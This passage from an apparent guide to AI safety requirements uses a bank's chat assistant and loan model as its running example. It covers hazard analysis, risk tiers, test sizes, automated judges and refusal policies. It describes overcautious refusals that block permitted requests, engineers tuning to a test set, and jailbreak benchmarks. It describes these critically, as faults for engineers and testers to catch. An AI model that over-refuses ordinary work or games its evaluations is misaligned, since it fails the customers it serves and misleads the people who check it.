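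For the loan model, the goal might be that every declined applicant receives the true main reasons. Its negation is that at least one of them doesn't. That could happen if the letter contains no reasons, if the reasons come from an old version of the model, or if a loan officer declined the application on other grounds but the letter gave the model's reasons. The analyst deals with each obstacle, usually by preventing it, making it less likely, limiting its effects, giving the job to someone else or weakening the goal. For the last obstacle, the bank could require loan officers to record their own reasons and have the letter software use those.

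The method takes goals and facts about the setting and produces obstacles and revised goals. The definition of completeness gives a team a point at which to stop, but it depends on D. An analyst who wrongly believes that the model makes every decision will miss the obstacle involving the loan officer, and the set of obstacles will still pass the test for completeness. The method suits duties that the bank can state exactly, such as giving true reasons, better than goals like "do customers no harm", because nobody can say precisely what would count as failing to meet them. A later method for deciding when an AI system should hand over to a person builds on KAOS.

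### Finding hazards by thinking like an attacker

The NCSC and CISA guidelines recommend threat modelling at the design stage. It starts from a diagram of the system and its data flows and ends with a list of threats. A questionnaire can make this quicker and more consistent. *Project GuardRail*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a library of 53 threats that teams work through at the design stage, in addition to their usual security and privacy threat models.

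The questions depend on the type of system. Every AI application has to meet 28 baseline requirements. A system that keeps learning after release has 6 more, and one that either trains on user data or interacts with users has 19 more. Generative AI adds up to four questions. If the bank's assistant doesn't learn from its conversations, it has to meet 47 requirements, plus the generative questions. The loan model doesn't interact with users, but it was trained on past customers' repayment records. If those count as user data, it has to meet the same 47 requirements.

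A questionnaire like this takes little effort to use, and a team with no security specialist can at least find out what it hasn't thought about. The drawback is that every team gets the same questions, whether or not they fit its product.

Khlaaf argues that threat modelling on its own is a poor way to find the harms that an AI system causes, because security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. At the bank, threat modelling would quickly identify the risk of a thief extracting another customer's data, but it would be much less likely to identify the risk of a false reason in a decline letter, because there is no attacker. Khlaaf would treat threats as one kind of hazard and make threat modelling part of a wider safety assessment. That seems right for a bank, where the security team often already has a threat-modelling process and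 may assume that it covers everything.

### From the system to the model

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York wrote AMLAS to connect the hazards of a whole system to the model that engineers train and test. It starts from the system's safety requirements, so the hazard analysis has to come first.

Their main example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The system needs to know where people are, and this need becomes more specific at each stage:

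| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of the system's safety that falls to the detection component | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position |
| Requirement in terms the model can meet | Draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them |
| Performance | Locate the specified feature to within 5 pixels, and detect people in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
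| Robustness | Perform as required across the expected range of lighting, and whatever a person's pose |

The numbers are illustrative. An accuracy of 0.93 would be alarming if the camera were the car's only protection, and Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to consider what other components and people contribute before deciding how well the model must perform. They then have experts review the requirements, or use simulation to test whether a system that met them would be safe. A model could meet every requirement in the table and still miss a child partly hidden by a parked van, if nobody had thought to include such cases in the data.

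They also warn against relying on a single measure, because some errors are more harmful than others. For example, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 could kill someone, while one that misreads it as 30 is a nuisance.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples and then stay fixed. The bank's loan model is one of these, though Hawkins and colleagues had cars and medical devices in mind. Suppose the system requirement is that the bank must not decline anyone because of their ethnicity. The corresponding requirement for the model is that its score must not depend on ethnicity, directly or through other facts about the applicant. A performance requirement could limit the difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. A robustness requirement could cover applicants with irregular incomes, who may be more common in some groups than others.

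These lead to requirements on the training data. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of whose training data came from men. They argue that the developers should have specified a balance between the sexes, because hospitals would use the model for both. Before training starts, the bank could likewise specify a minimum number of past loans from each group.

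The chat assistant fits AMLAS less well because the bank didn't train the language model and can't set requirements for its data. The bank can still separate what the whole system must achieve from what it expects of the language model, and assign as little as possible to the model.

### How strict the controls should be

A bank with dozens of AI systems can't give all of them this much attention, so it sorts them into risk tiers, which are classes of use ranked by possible harm. It applies stricter controls to the higher tiers.

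The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for turning a risk assessment into a list of requirements on 4 November 2026. It announced the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.

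In its framework for bank examiners, the officials who inspect banks, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is not a criterion, so in the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

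The bank's assistant could move between tiers without any change to its language model. If it drafts replies for staff to edit, they can catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. If it answers customers directly, nobody checks its replies first. If the bank then lets it change repayment dates, a mistake alters someone's debts. Even if the loan model were a one-page points table, it would still belong near the top because it contributes to 12,000 refusals a month.

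A higher tier might mean that people outside the project test the system, that a person approves each action, and that the bank rehearses switching it off. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and how broad the system's permissions are. The OCC also distinguishes a person who approves an output before anyone uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene.

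Oversight is the easiest of the three criteria to exaggerate. If a loan officer spent ten minutes on each of the 12,000 applications declined each month, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time jobs. A bank that assigns two people to the task has human oversight only on paper. Khlaaf's list of roles for people who supervise AI includes "warm body", and a bank shouldn't lower a system's tier because someone fills that role.

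According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The OCC's wording mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. The OCC also considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents, and points to separate guidance on model risk for other models. The framework therefore clearly covers the assistant but mostly doesn't cover the loan model. Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore the list, because its examiner is likely to ask about the items on it.

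The Association of Banks in Singapore goes further than tiers by mapping risks to guardrails. Its members sorted more than thirty uses of generative AI into seven categories, such as translation and document summaries, and identified the risks common to each. They then matched ten risks to nine kinds of guardrail, each with specific controls. To catch invented facts, for example, a bank can have a second model check each answer before the customer sees it, then reject the answer, generate it again or add a caution.

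This handbook, too, starts with risk tiering. A simple internal tool may need only a few of the cheaper guardrails, while a complex system that deals with clients may need all of them. The association advises banks not to run a use they can't afford to run responsibly. A product owner's critics can cite this advice, which is unusually blunt for an industry handbook.

A bank can save weeks by starting from such a map, but the map isn't enough on its own. The working group left data leaks, which were outside its expertise, to the association's cybersecurity committee, so a team that used only this handbook would miss one of the assistant's most serious hazards. The handbook also leaves each bank to choose its own measures and pass marks, so the team still has to write the requirements.

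### Six hazards at the bank

The table gives a requirement and a residual risk for each of six hazards. The first four hazards concern the assistant and the last two the loan model. Where a requirement refers to an agreed limit, the bank would have to fill in a number.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Main control | Requirement | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer contains usable help with fraud | A landlord or lender relies on a forged payslip | A filter checks each draft answer | On a fixed test set, the miss rate for fraud requests stays within the agreed limit | Some requests get through, especially in new wording |
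| An answer contains another customer's data | A stranger or an abusive partner learns about someone's spending | The account system checks the customer's rights | The account system rejects every request for records that the logged-in customer has no right to see, whatever the assistant sends | Someone logs in with a stolen password |
| The assistant recommends an investment without a licence to advise | A customer puts their savings into something unsuitable | The assistant detects the topic and offers a licensed adviser | When a customer asks what to invest in, the assistant recommends nothing and offers an adviser, within the agreed error limit | A customer treats general information as a recommendation |
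| An answer states false loan terms | A customer borrows more than they can afford | Ordinary code inserts rates and fees from the product database | Every rate and fee matches the database when the assistant sends the answer | The database is wrong, or the surrounding text misleads |
| A decline letter gives an untruthful reason | An applicant pays off the wrong debt and fails again | The letter software holds any letter with unconfirmed reasons | No letter leaves until an independent recalculation confirms its reasons | The applicant misunderstands a true reason |
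| The model uses a proxy for a protected trait, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity | The bank declines people who would have repaid | The team removes the proxy and retrains the model | Before each release, the team tests whether the inputs jointly predict the trait, and differences between groups stay within agreed limits | The bank lacks the data to detect some proxies |

The words "every" and "no" appear only where ordinary code can enforce the rule. The rows on fraud and investment advice allow some error, which is a reason to reconsider both hazards and whether the assistant could be less useful to a fraudster. For instance, it doesn't need to be able to produce a formatted payslip.

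The rows also need different people. The account system's engineers can protect customer data without knowing anything about AI. The bank needs a statistician and a lawyer to deal with the proxy, and it needs them before training starts.

### Doing what the maker wanted, safely

A team could follow all seven steps and still start from the wrong place if it confuses safety with meeting the system's intent, which is Khlaaf's main complaint about AI developers. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values or wishes. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, because it describes what people want from the product. Safety concerns the harm the product can do to others, even when it does exactly what its makers wanted.

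Khlaaf illustrates the difference between system and safety requirements with a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but a car could do this every time and still cause crashes. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

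The bank's loan model has the same problem. It is meant to predict who will repay. A postcode may improve the predictions, and a team that measures success by accuracy will keep it, even if it leads the bank to decline people because of where their ethnic group tends to live. The assistant is meant to help customers, some of whom may be forgers.

Someone who works on alignment could answer that human values include not hurting people, so an aligned system would be safe by definition. Khlaaf replies that well-meant specifications still have harmful results that nobody foresaw, so a separate risk assessment is necessary however good the intentions are. This is convincing as advice about process, but the line between the two kinds of requirement is less sharp than Khlaaf suggests, since an analyst using KAOS can write "avoid misleading applicants" as a goal like any other. The practical danger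 is that a team asks only the product owner what the system should do, and gets a list of the product owner's wishes that leaves out the interests of declined applicants and defrauded landlords.

### Hazards that nobody can list

A more basic objection to the whole procedure is that no team could list every hazard of a general-purpose language model, which can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. Requirements based on an incomplete list could give the bank false confidence.

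Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to write even a credible set of safety requirements for a model that takes over complex judgements in an open setting, and harder still to write a complete one. Khlaaf goes further and considers it impossible to evaluate the risks of general-purpose models until someone defines what the models are for.

Khlaaf proposes limiting the domain and assessing each intended use separately. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Similarly, the bank only needs to know what could go wrong when retail customers ask the language model about accounts and loans. That is still a long list, but people who know banking can work on it.

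Writing down a limit doesn't enforce it, however. The language model behind the assistant can still give medical advice if a customer asks, so the limit has to become a requirement with its own control and test. The reply also helps the bank more than it helps the model's supplier, which sells the same model to thousands of companies and can't assess every use.

The bank can then add a requirement for cases nobody foresaw. For the assistant, it might be: "If a request matches none of the permitted topics, the assistant must not answer it from general knowledge. It must offer a member of staff and log the request." Someone would review the log each week and add any new hazards to the list. For the loan model, the equivalent is to send an application to a loan officer if the applicant differs too much from past borrowers in the training data.

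This caution would add to the staff's workload. Of the assistant's 1,000,000 conversations a month, 995,000 contain no disallowed request. If 1% of those fell outside the permitted topics, staff would receive 9,950 extra conversations a month, many of them from people with reasonable questions. The bank would have to widen the list of permitted topics as it learned what customers ask.

The requirement also works only if the system can detect that a case is unfamiliar. A new type of fraud may look like an ordinary question about payslips, match a permitted topic and get a helpful answer. Tight limits on the assistant's access are the best protection against a trick the bank has never seen, because they don't depend on recognising it.

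## Writing requirements that can be tested

Several of the bank's requirements still refer to an "agreed limit". To set each limit, the bank needs a number, a reason for choosing it, and a test that the system could fail.

### The seven parts

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, includes "safe" in a list of words that nobody can verify, along with "adequate" and "user-friendly". "This chatbot must have safety breaks" has the same fault. A testable version needs seven parts, and for disallowed requests to the assistant they might be:

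| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condition | A customer's message, alone or combined with earlier ones, asks for something the policy disallows |
| Required behaviour | The assistant gives no usable part of the help, tells the customer it can't assist, and offers a permitted alternative or a member of staff |
| Permitted failure rate | A miss rate of at most 0.1%, shown with 95% confidence |
| Population of cases | Requests that retail customers and fraudsters could plausibly make, including disguised ones and ones spread over several messages, in a mix that the bank fixes in advance |
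| Method of judging | Two trained reviewers apply written criteria, and a third settles disagreements |
| Behaviour when the guardrail fails | If a check on a draft answer gives no verdict within two seconds, the assistant doesn't send the draft and offers a member of staff |
| Owner | The head of customer policy, who approves any change |

The population matters because a miss rate describes only the requests used to measure it. For example, almost any assistant would have a low miss rate on 3,000 requests from people who said they were forgers.

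The guardrail itself can fail, because a filter is software and will sometimes crash or respond too slowly. If the assistant carries on without it, customers get unchecked answers until somebody notices. Holding the answers back is safer but disrupts service for many customers, since the assistant handles about 1,400 conversations an hour. The bank could still use ordinary code to provide balances and opening hours. A tester can check all of this by switching the filter off.

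NASA advises engineers to put only one thought in each requirement and to leave out the names of responsible people. The bank can do this by numbering the rows separately and recording the owner alongside them. It still needs to name an owner, because somebody has to decide what happens when the test result is 0.12%. It also needs a separate limit on false refusals, since an assistant that refused every request would never miss a disallowed one.

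### Deriving the 0.1%

The bank should derive the limit from the amount of harm it will tolerate. Suppose the policymaker decides on 5 harmful answers a month, counting every disallowed request that the assistant fulfils as one harmful answer. The assistant receives 5,000 disallowed requests a month, so:

maximum miss rate = 5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1%

This is ten times stricter than the 1% in the earlier illustration.

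People who agree on a limit of "5 a month" can have quite different limits in mind. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 5 a month is only the average, and the assistant would exceed it by chance in about 38% of months. If the policymaker meant that this should happen in only one month out of 20, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%.

The figure of 5,000 disallowed requests a month is also a forecast until the assistant is in use. If a trick spreads among fraudsters and these requests double, the same miss rate produces 10 harmful answers a month. NASA's checklist calls for a written rationale with every requirement, including its assumptions. If the bank records the 5 harmful answers and 5,000 requests behind the 0.1%, anyone can recalculate the rate when the traffic changes.

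### How many test requests

A test can make a miss rate above 0.1% implausible, but it can't prove that the rate is below 0.1%. If the test is designed for 95% confidence, an assistant with a true miss rate of 0.1% or worse would pass at most 5% of the time.

Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of independent test requests. The chance that the assistant gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives:

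n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a limit of 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. The exact figure is 2,995. *Sample size required for no failures*, a page in the documentation for the engineering software reliability, gives the same figure for a batch of LEDs that must be 99.9% reliable.

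If there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations could still have a complication rate of 3%.

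The requirement has to include a confidence level. A technical report from JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains that the same test result fits many combinations of failure rate and confidence. After 3,000 passes, the bank could report a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, below 0.15% with 99% confidence, or below 0.05% with 78% confidence. If the requirement doesn't set the confidence level, a supplier will be tempted to quote the 0.05%.

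A test that allows no failures is also hard for a good assistant to pass. The bank can allow some failures if it runs more tests:

| Failures allowed | Test requests needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant with an error rate of half the limit will probably fail all three tests. The engineers therefore have to aim for a rate well below 0.1%, and the bank should tell them this at the design stage.

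The bank also has to choose its test before it sees any results. Suppose it plans to pass the assistant only if 3,000 requests produce no failures, but it finds one failure and runs another 1,750 requests in the hope of passing with just that one. Under that procedure, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

These numbers are large for one bank but not for the industry. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a safety test with 12,000 private prompts in each language. The test's top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to break the rules, so the bank's limit has a precedent. However, MLCommons calls this level an ideal goal. The test also covers only a single message and a single reply, while a fraudster could spread a request over ten messages.

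### When 3,000 passes mean less than they seem to

**Test cases can differ from real traffic.** Suppose the assistant misses 0.02% of blunt requests and 2% of disguised ones. It has a 55% chance of passing a test of 3,000 blunt requests without a failure. If a tenth of real disallowed requests are disguised, its true miss rate is about 0.22%, or 11 harmful answers a month. Before release, the bank can take examples from its fraud team, its call centre and people hired to attack the assistant. After release, it should compare the test set with what customers ask. Even a good sample goes out of date, because fraudsters change their wording when they find something that works.

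A team can produce 3,000 requests in an afternoon by having a language model reword 100 originals 30 times each. If the assistant treats every version of a request the same way, the team has effectively run only 100 tests, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate. The rule, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback state it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, requires independent tests. Rewording is still useful for finding weaknesses, but the bank should count all versions of a request as one test when it calculates the miss rate.

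**Tuning on the test set.** If engineers see which requests failed, fix those and run the same test again, the assistant will eventually pass without having improved much on anything else. MLCommons provides practice tests for developers who want to tune their systems and keeps them separate from its official test. The bank can also keep two sets, one that engineers use as often as they like and one that is hidden from them. Once engineers have seen the failures in the hidden set, it becomes practice material and the bank needs a new one.

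### Errors by an automated judge

Having two people read 3,000 answers is slow, so many teams have a second language model judge them. The judge makes errors too, and with a limit as low as 0.1%, its errors can easily outnumber the assistant's.

Let d be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, and m the true miss rate. The share of all answers that it flags is then:

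f + (d − f) × m

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. An assistant that gives no harmful answers would have 2% of its answers flagged, or 60 out of 3,000. An assistant at the 0.1% limit would have 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.001 = 2.088% flagged, or about 63. Chance would typically move the count by 7 or 8, so the test can't distinguish the two assistants. Counting every flagged answer as a miss would also give the first assistant a miss rate of about 2%, twenty times the limit.

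Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the formula to estimate the true rate from the judge's count. They estimate d and f from a smaller set of human-labelled answers, and widen the margin of error to allow for uncertainty in both this set and the larger one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to decide whether a failure rate is below a set limit, with a stricter pass mark when there are few human labels. However, their main example uses a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

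It is simpler for the bank to have people read every answer the judge flags, about 60 in total, which removes the false alarms. This review doesn't catch the 10% of harmful answers that the judge misses, so the bank needs about 3,300 test requests instead of 3,000 to support the same limit. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the bank needs 6,000.

To measure how often the judge misses harmful answers, the bank needs examples of them, and a good assistant produces very few. The bank could collect them from a version of the assistant without guardrails, but those may be easier for the judge to recognise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it evaluates, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. The bank should therefore check the judge again when the supplier replaces the language model.

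Judges can be much worse than the one in this example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whether people can trick a model into breaking its rules. The best combination of judges available for it passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

More elaborate instructions may not improve an automated grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing a language model to grade open-ended answers, using four sets of answers that experts had already graded. A single plain set of criteria worked best. Automatically optimised instructions did worse, in some cases because they fitted the practice data too closely. Dev and colleagues advise checking any automated grader against experts in the field before relying on it. For the bank, those experts are its own fraud and compliance staff.

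### From a system's target to a component's

The 0.1% target applies to the whole assistant, but engineers build it in parts and need to know how good each part must be. Aviation engineers have long had a method for dividing a target among hardware components, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends it to a neural network.

The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The derivation has four steps:

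1. Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. An analysis of how the parts could fail together leaves the sign detector with a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses a sign if the network fails on 7 or more images.
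4. If the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of 7 or more failures. It equals the limit when the network misses 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

On this calculation, the system would miss only about one sign in 20,000, even though its network misses one image in ten. A team that started from the network and demanded the highest accuracy it could get could not have known whether 90% was enough.

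The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent, because 12 images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same fog. In the worst case, the network fails on all 12 or on none, and the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times its limit. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements, though not when they verify them. This is only safe if they also test the whole system, because the network could meet its 10% limit while the system exceeded its own.

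The bank has the same problem with layers of guardrails. If the language model fulfils 2% of disallowed requests and a filter lets through 5% of the harmful answers that reach it, multiplying the two gives 0.1%, exactly the limit. The actual rate could be higher, because a request that disguises forgery as a design exercise might well get past both. The bank can use this calculation to set each team's target, but it has to run the 3,000 requests through the complete assistant to check that it meets the limit.

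### Why "95% accuracy" is a poor safety requirement

Teams often write a single accuracy figure instead, such as "the assistant must handle requests with 95% accuracy". Only 5,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 monthly conversations contain a disallowed request. An assistant with no guardrails would fulfill every request, so it would handle the other 995,000 conversations correctly and score 99.5%.

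A 95% accuracy requirement would allow the loan model to make 2,000 wrong decisions out of 40,000 each month. Lending to someone who can't repay and refusing someone who could would count as equal errors. The overall figure can also hide differences between groups. If the model is right for 86% of a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and for 96% of everyone else, it is still 95% accurate overall. And the bank can't calculate accuracy without knowing which declined applicants would have repaid.

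A miss rate is better because it counts only the error that does harm, but it doesn't fully measure safety. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) point out in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that even a high detection rate doesn't make a system safe, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation. Five answers that slightly improve a forged payslip do less harm than one that tells an abusive partner where a customer has been shopping. The bank can set a separate miss-rate limit for the most serious requests, but each limit then needs its own test set.

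Their survey, which draws heavily on self-driving car research, found few systematic attempts to derive machine learning requirements and link them to the safety of the whole system. The York methods, including AMLAS, which Hawkins co-wrote, don't give detailed guidance on how to word a requirement or judge whether it is good enough. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of robustness. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) has since worked through an example for a car's perception system.

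*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) reports a similar gap for wider goals such as fairness. Its own sample entries for a hiring system include "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which a tester could not test.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider a complete specification impractical, partly because some concepts have no full definition. Nobody can list everything that counts as a pedestrian, or as help with fraud. People also apply such concepts inconsistently. In one experiment that the survey describes, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. If the bank's reviewers were that inconsistent about harmful answers, the variation in their labels would far exceed a limit of 0.1%. A structured labelling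 tool made people more consistent. The survey favours partial specification, in which a team writes down what it can define and monitors the system in use for the rest.

### A catalogue of allowed and disallowed behaviour

The bank can write its partial specification as a catalogue, with one entry for each kind of request. Modern Analyst's *Guardrails Catalog* (2026), a trade article for business analysts, proposes nine fields for each entry: a title, where it applies, what triggers it, what the system must not do, what it may do, what it must do instead, the wording the user sees, what happens in case of doubt, and how to test it. Part of the bank's catalogue might look like this:

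| Customer's request | Not allowed | Allowed | In case of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a false payslip | Instructions, templates or corrections | General signs that a payslip is forged | Give the general signs only |
| A full card number | Showing it | The last four digits, after login | Show nothing and offer staff |
| A new repayment date | Changing it without confirmation | Changing it after the customer confirms a summary | Ask which loan the customer means |

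The analyst can turn each entry into a test by writing it as a situation, an event and a result. *Given* a logged-in customer, *when* the customer asks for a payslip with a higher salary, *then* the assistant must not help and must use the approved refusal. An entry is unfinished if a colleague has to ask questions before writing a test from it.

Putting neighbouring cases side by side also exposes contradictions like those Hong and colleagues found in benchmarks. A lawyer and a product owner may both approve the rule against forgery and not realise they disagree until they consider the landlord who wants to recognise a forged payslip.

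Modern Analyst recommends starting with ten things that must never happen and expanding the catalogue after release. This is a sensible way to finish a first version, but the bank shouldn't open the assistant to the public with only ten entries. Reviewers can add cases from later tests and the log of unfamiliar requests.

The nine fields don't include a permitted failure rate or an owner. Judging by the article's examples, a tester would try a prohibited request and check that the system refuses. One attempt is often enough to test a permission in ordinary code, but a language model that refuses once may comply on the two-hundredth attempt. The bank should link each entry to a permitted failure rate and a group of test requests, and can set one rate for several related entries.

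### False precision

A sceptic could reasonably object that the 0.1% only looks scientific. The 5 is a judgement, the 5,000 is a forecast, some of the test requests are invented, and reviewers disagree about what counts as harmful. Executives may read "0.1%, with 95% confidence" as a fact about the assistant, but the 95% accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. Feng, Shen and colleagues themselves warn against relying too much on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

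Aviation offers some support for this objection. Pai explains that its guidelines deliberately set no failure rates for ordinary software, and instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would do more harm. But engineers can trace a fault in ordinary code to a specific line, which they can't do with a neural network, and Pai expects aviation rules to also require numerical targets for learned components.

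The bank should keep the number, but as a decision rule, not a forecast. Its main advantage is that people can challenge each assumption behind it. A useful question from NASA's checklist is what the worst result would be if the tolerance were doubled or tripled. If nobody at the bank can describe a difference between 5 and 10 harmful answers a month, the 5 is arbitrary and the bank may be paying for thousands of unnecessary tests. If somebody can, the bank should include the description in the rationale.

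A qualitative requirement is better when nobody can sensibly count failures. For example, a bank's assistant should write considerately to a customer whose husband has died, but a "tactlessness rate of at most 2%" would add nothing to that requirement. The bank could instead require two bereavement advisers to read 50 sample conversations before each release and both approve them. This is testable because it specifies who judges the assistant, what they read and what result they must reach.

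For some functions, the bank can't run enough tests to show that the assistant meets the required limit. Suppose the assistant would make 100,000 payments a month and the bank would tolerate one wrong payment a year. The limit is then one error in 1,200,000 payments, and by the rule of three, the bank would need 3,600,000 test payments without an error. In this case, the bank should ban the assistant from making payments and have the account system reject any payment instruction from it. Customers can keep using the existing payments page.

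## Requirements for refusing disallowed requests

The bank can't measure a miss rate until its staff agree which requests are disallowed and how the assistant should respond to each. A flat refusal is often the wrong response. For example, a customer who asks which shares to buy needs a licensed adviser, and one who asks how fraudsters take over accounts should get a helpful answer that a fraudster couldn't use.

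### What the requirement must settle

The policymaker can choose among four responses: refuse, answer in part, redirect the customer to something else, or pass the conversation to a person. Examples near the boundary are a good way to find out whether everyone understands the categories alike:

| Customer's message | Response | What the assistant tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "Add a bonus to this payslip for me" | Refuse | It can't alter payslips, but it can explain how to apply with an irregular income |
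| "How do fraudsters take over accounts?" | Answer in part | The warning signs and how to protect an account, with no method that anyone could follow |
| "Should I move my savings into shares?" | Redirect | It can't recommend investments, but it can book a licensed adviser |
| "What did my husband spend last week?" | Refuse, unless the account is joint | It can show only accounts that the customer holds |
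| "I can't repay this and I can't go on" | Pass to a person at once | A member of staff is joining, and a crisis line is available now |

A filter for self-harm might block the message about debt, even though it isn't a disallowed request, and leave a customer in danger with "I can't help with that". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar case. A user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks a practical question that hints at suicide. OpenAI wants the model to offer support and suggest a crisis line, even though the user hasn't mentioned suicide.

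A refusal should state truthfully what the assistant can't do and what the customer can do next. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, because the model could have helped with the delay. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense for the bank too, since a forger can claim to be a landlord. A refusal can also reveal too much. If the assistant replies that it can't show the husband's account, it confirms that he has one, and if it explains which phrase triggered the filter, a fraudster knows what to reword.

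The rule also has to cover the whole conversation. A customer who has just been refused a forged payslip might ask which typeface employers use on payslips, a harmless question from anyone else. Under the Model Spec, a model should withhold help from a user who has revealed an illegal aim, even if it would give the same information in another context. The customer should still be able to check a balance, so the bank could require the assistant to consider the earlier request when judging related ones and to answer unrelated ones as usual. The bank must also decide whether this restriction applies to later conversations, because a customer can close the chat and start again.

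Finally, the limit has to hold in every language the bank serves. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 disallowed requests each month are in Spanish. If the assistant misses 1% of those and none of the English ones, its overall miss rate is 0.1% and it meets the limit, although all 5 harmful answers are in Spanish. The bank therefore needs a separate limit and test set for each language. It also needs a rule for the languages it doesn't serve, since the model may answer fluently in a language nobody at the bank has tested.

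### Universal harms and the bank's own limits

Almost any company would want its assistant to refuse to help with fraud, weapons or the sexual abuse of children. The supplier has usually trained the language model to refuse such requests, and the bank can buy filters and test sets that cover them.

Other limits depend on the bank's circumstances. Recommending a pension fund does no harm in itself, but the assistant has no licence to advise. The assistant should give a list of last week's transactions to the account holder and nobody else. A supplier can't train a model to keep these limits in advance, because the supplier doesn't know the bank's licences or who holds which account. The bank has to enforce them itself and write its own test requests.

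The supplier's training can also make a model too cautious for a bank. OpenAI lists it as a violation for a model to refuse to discuss "legal insider trading", in which company insiders buy or sell their own company's shares within the rules. Bank customers ask about many subjects that resemble financial crime, such as moving large sums abroad or recognising a fake cheque. The requirement should include permitted requests close to each prohibited category, so that testers can check whether the supplier's model already refuses them.

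### Answers about contract terms

An assistant can also do harm by answering a permitted question wrongly. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for bereavement fares retroactively. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow retroactive applications.

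Moffatt claimed the difference in price, $880 (Canadian). British Columbia's small-claims tribunal summarised the airline's defence by saying that Air Canada in effect "suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity" (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). The tribunal found for Moffatt. It held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024), and it awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

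The ruling isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, so its authority is limited. Its reasoning would still concern banks, because the tribunal did not expect a consumer to check one part of a website against another. Correct terms on a different page therefore didn't protect the airline.

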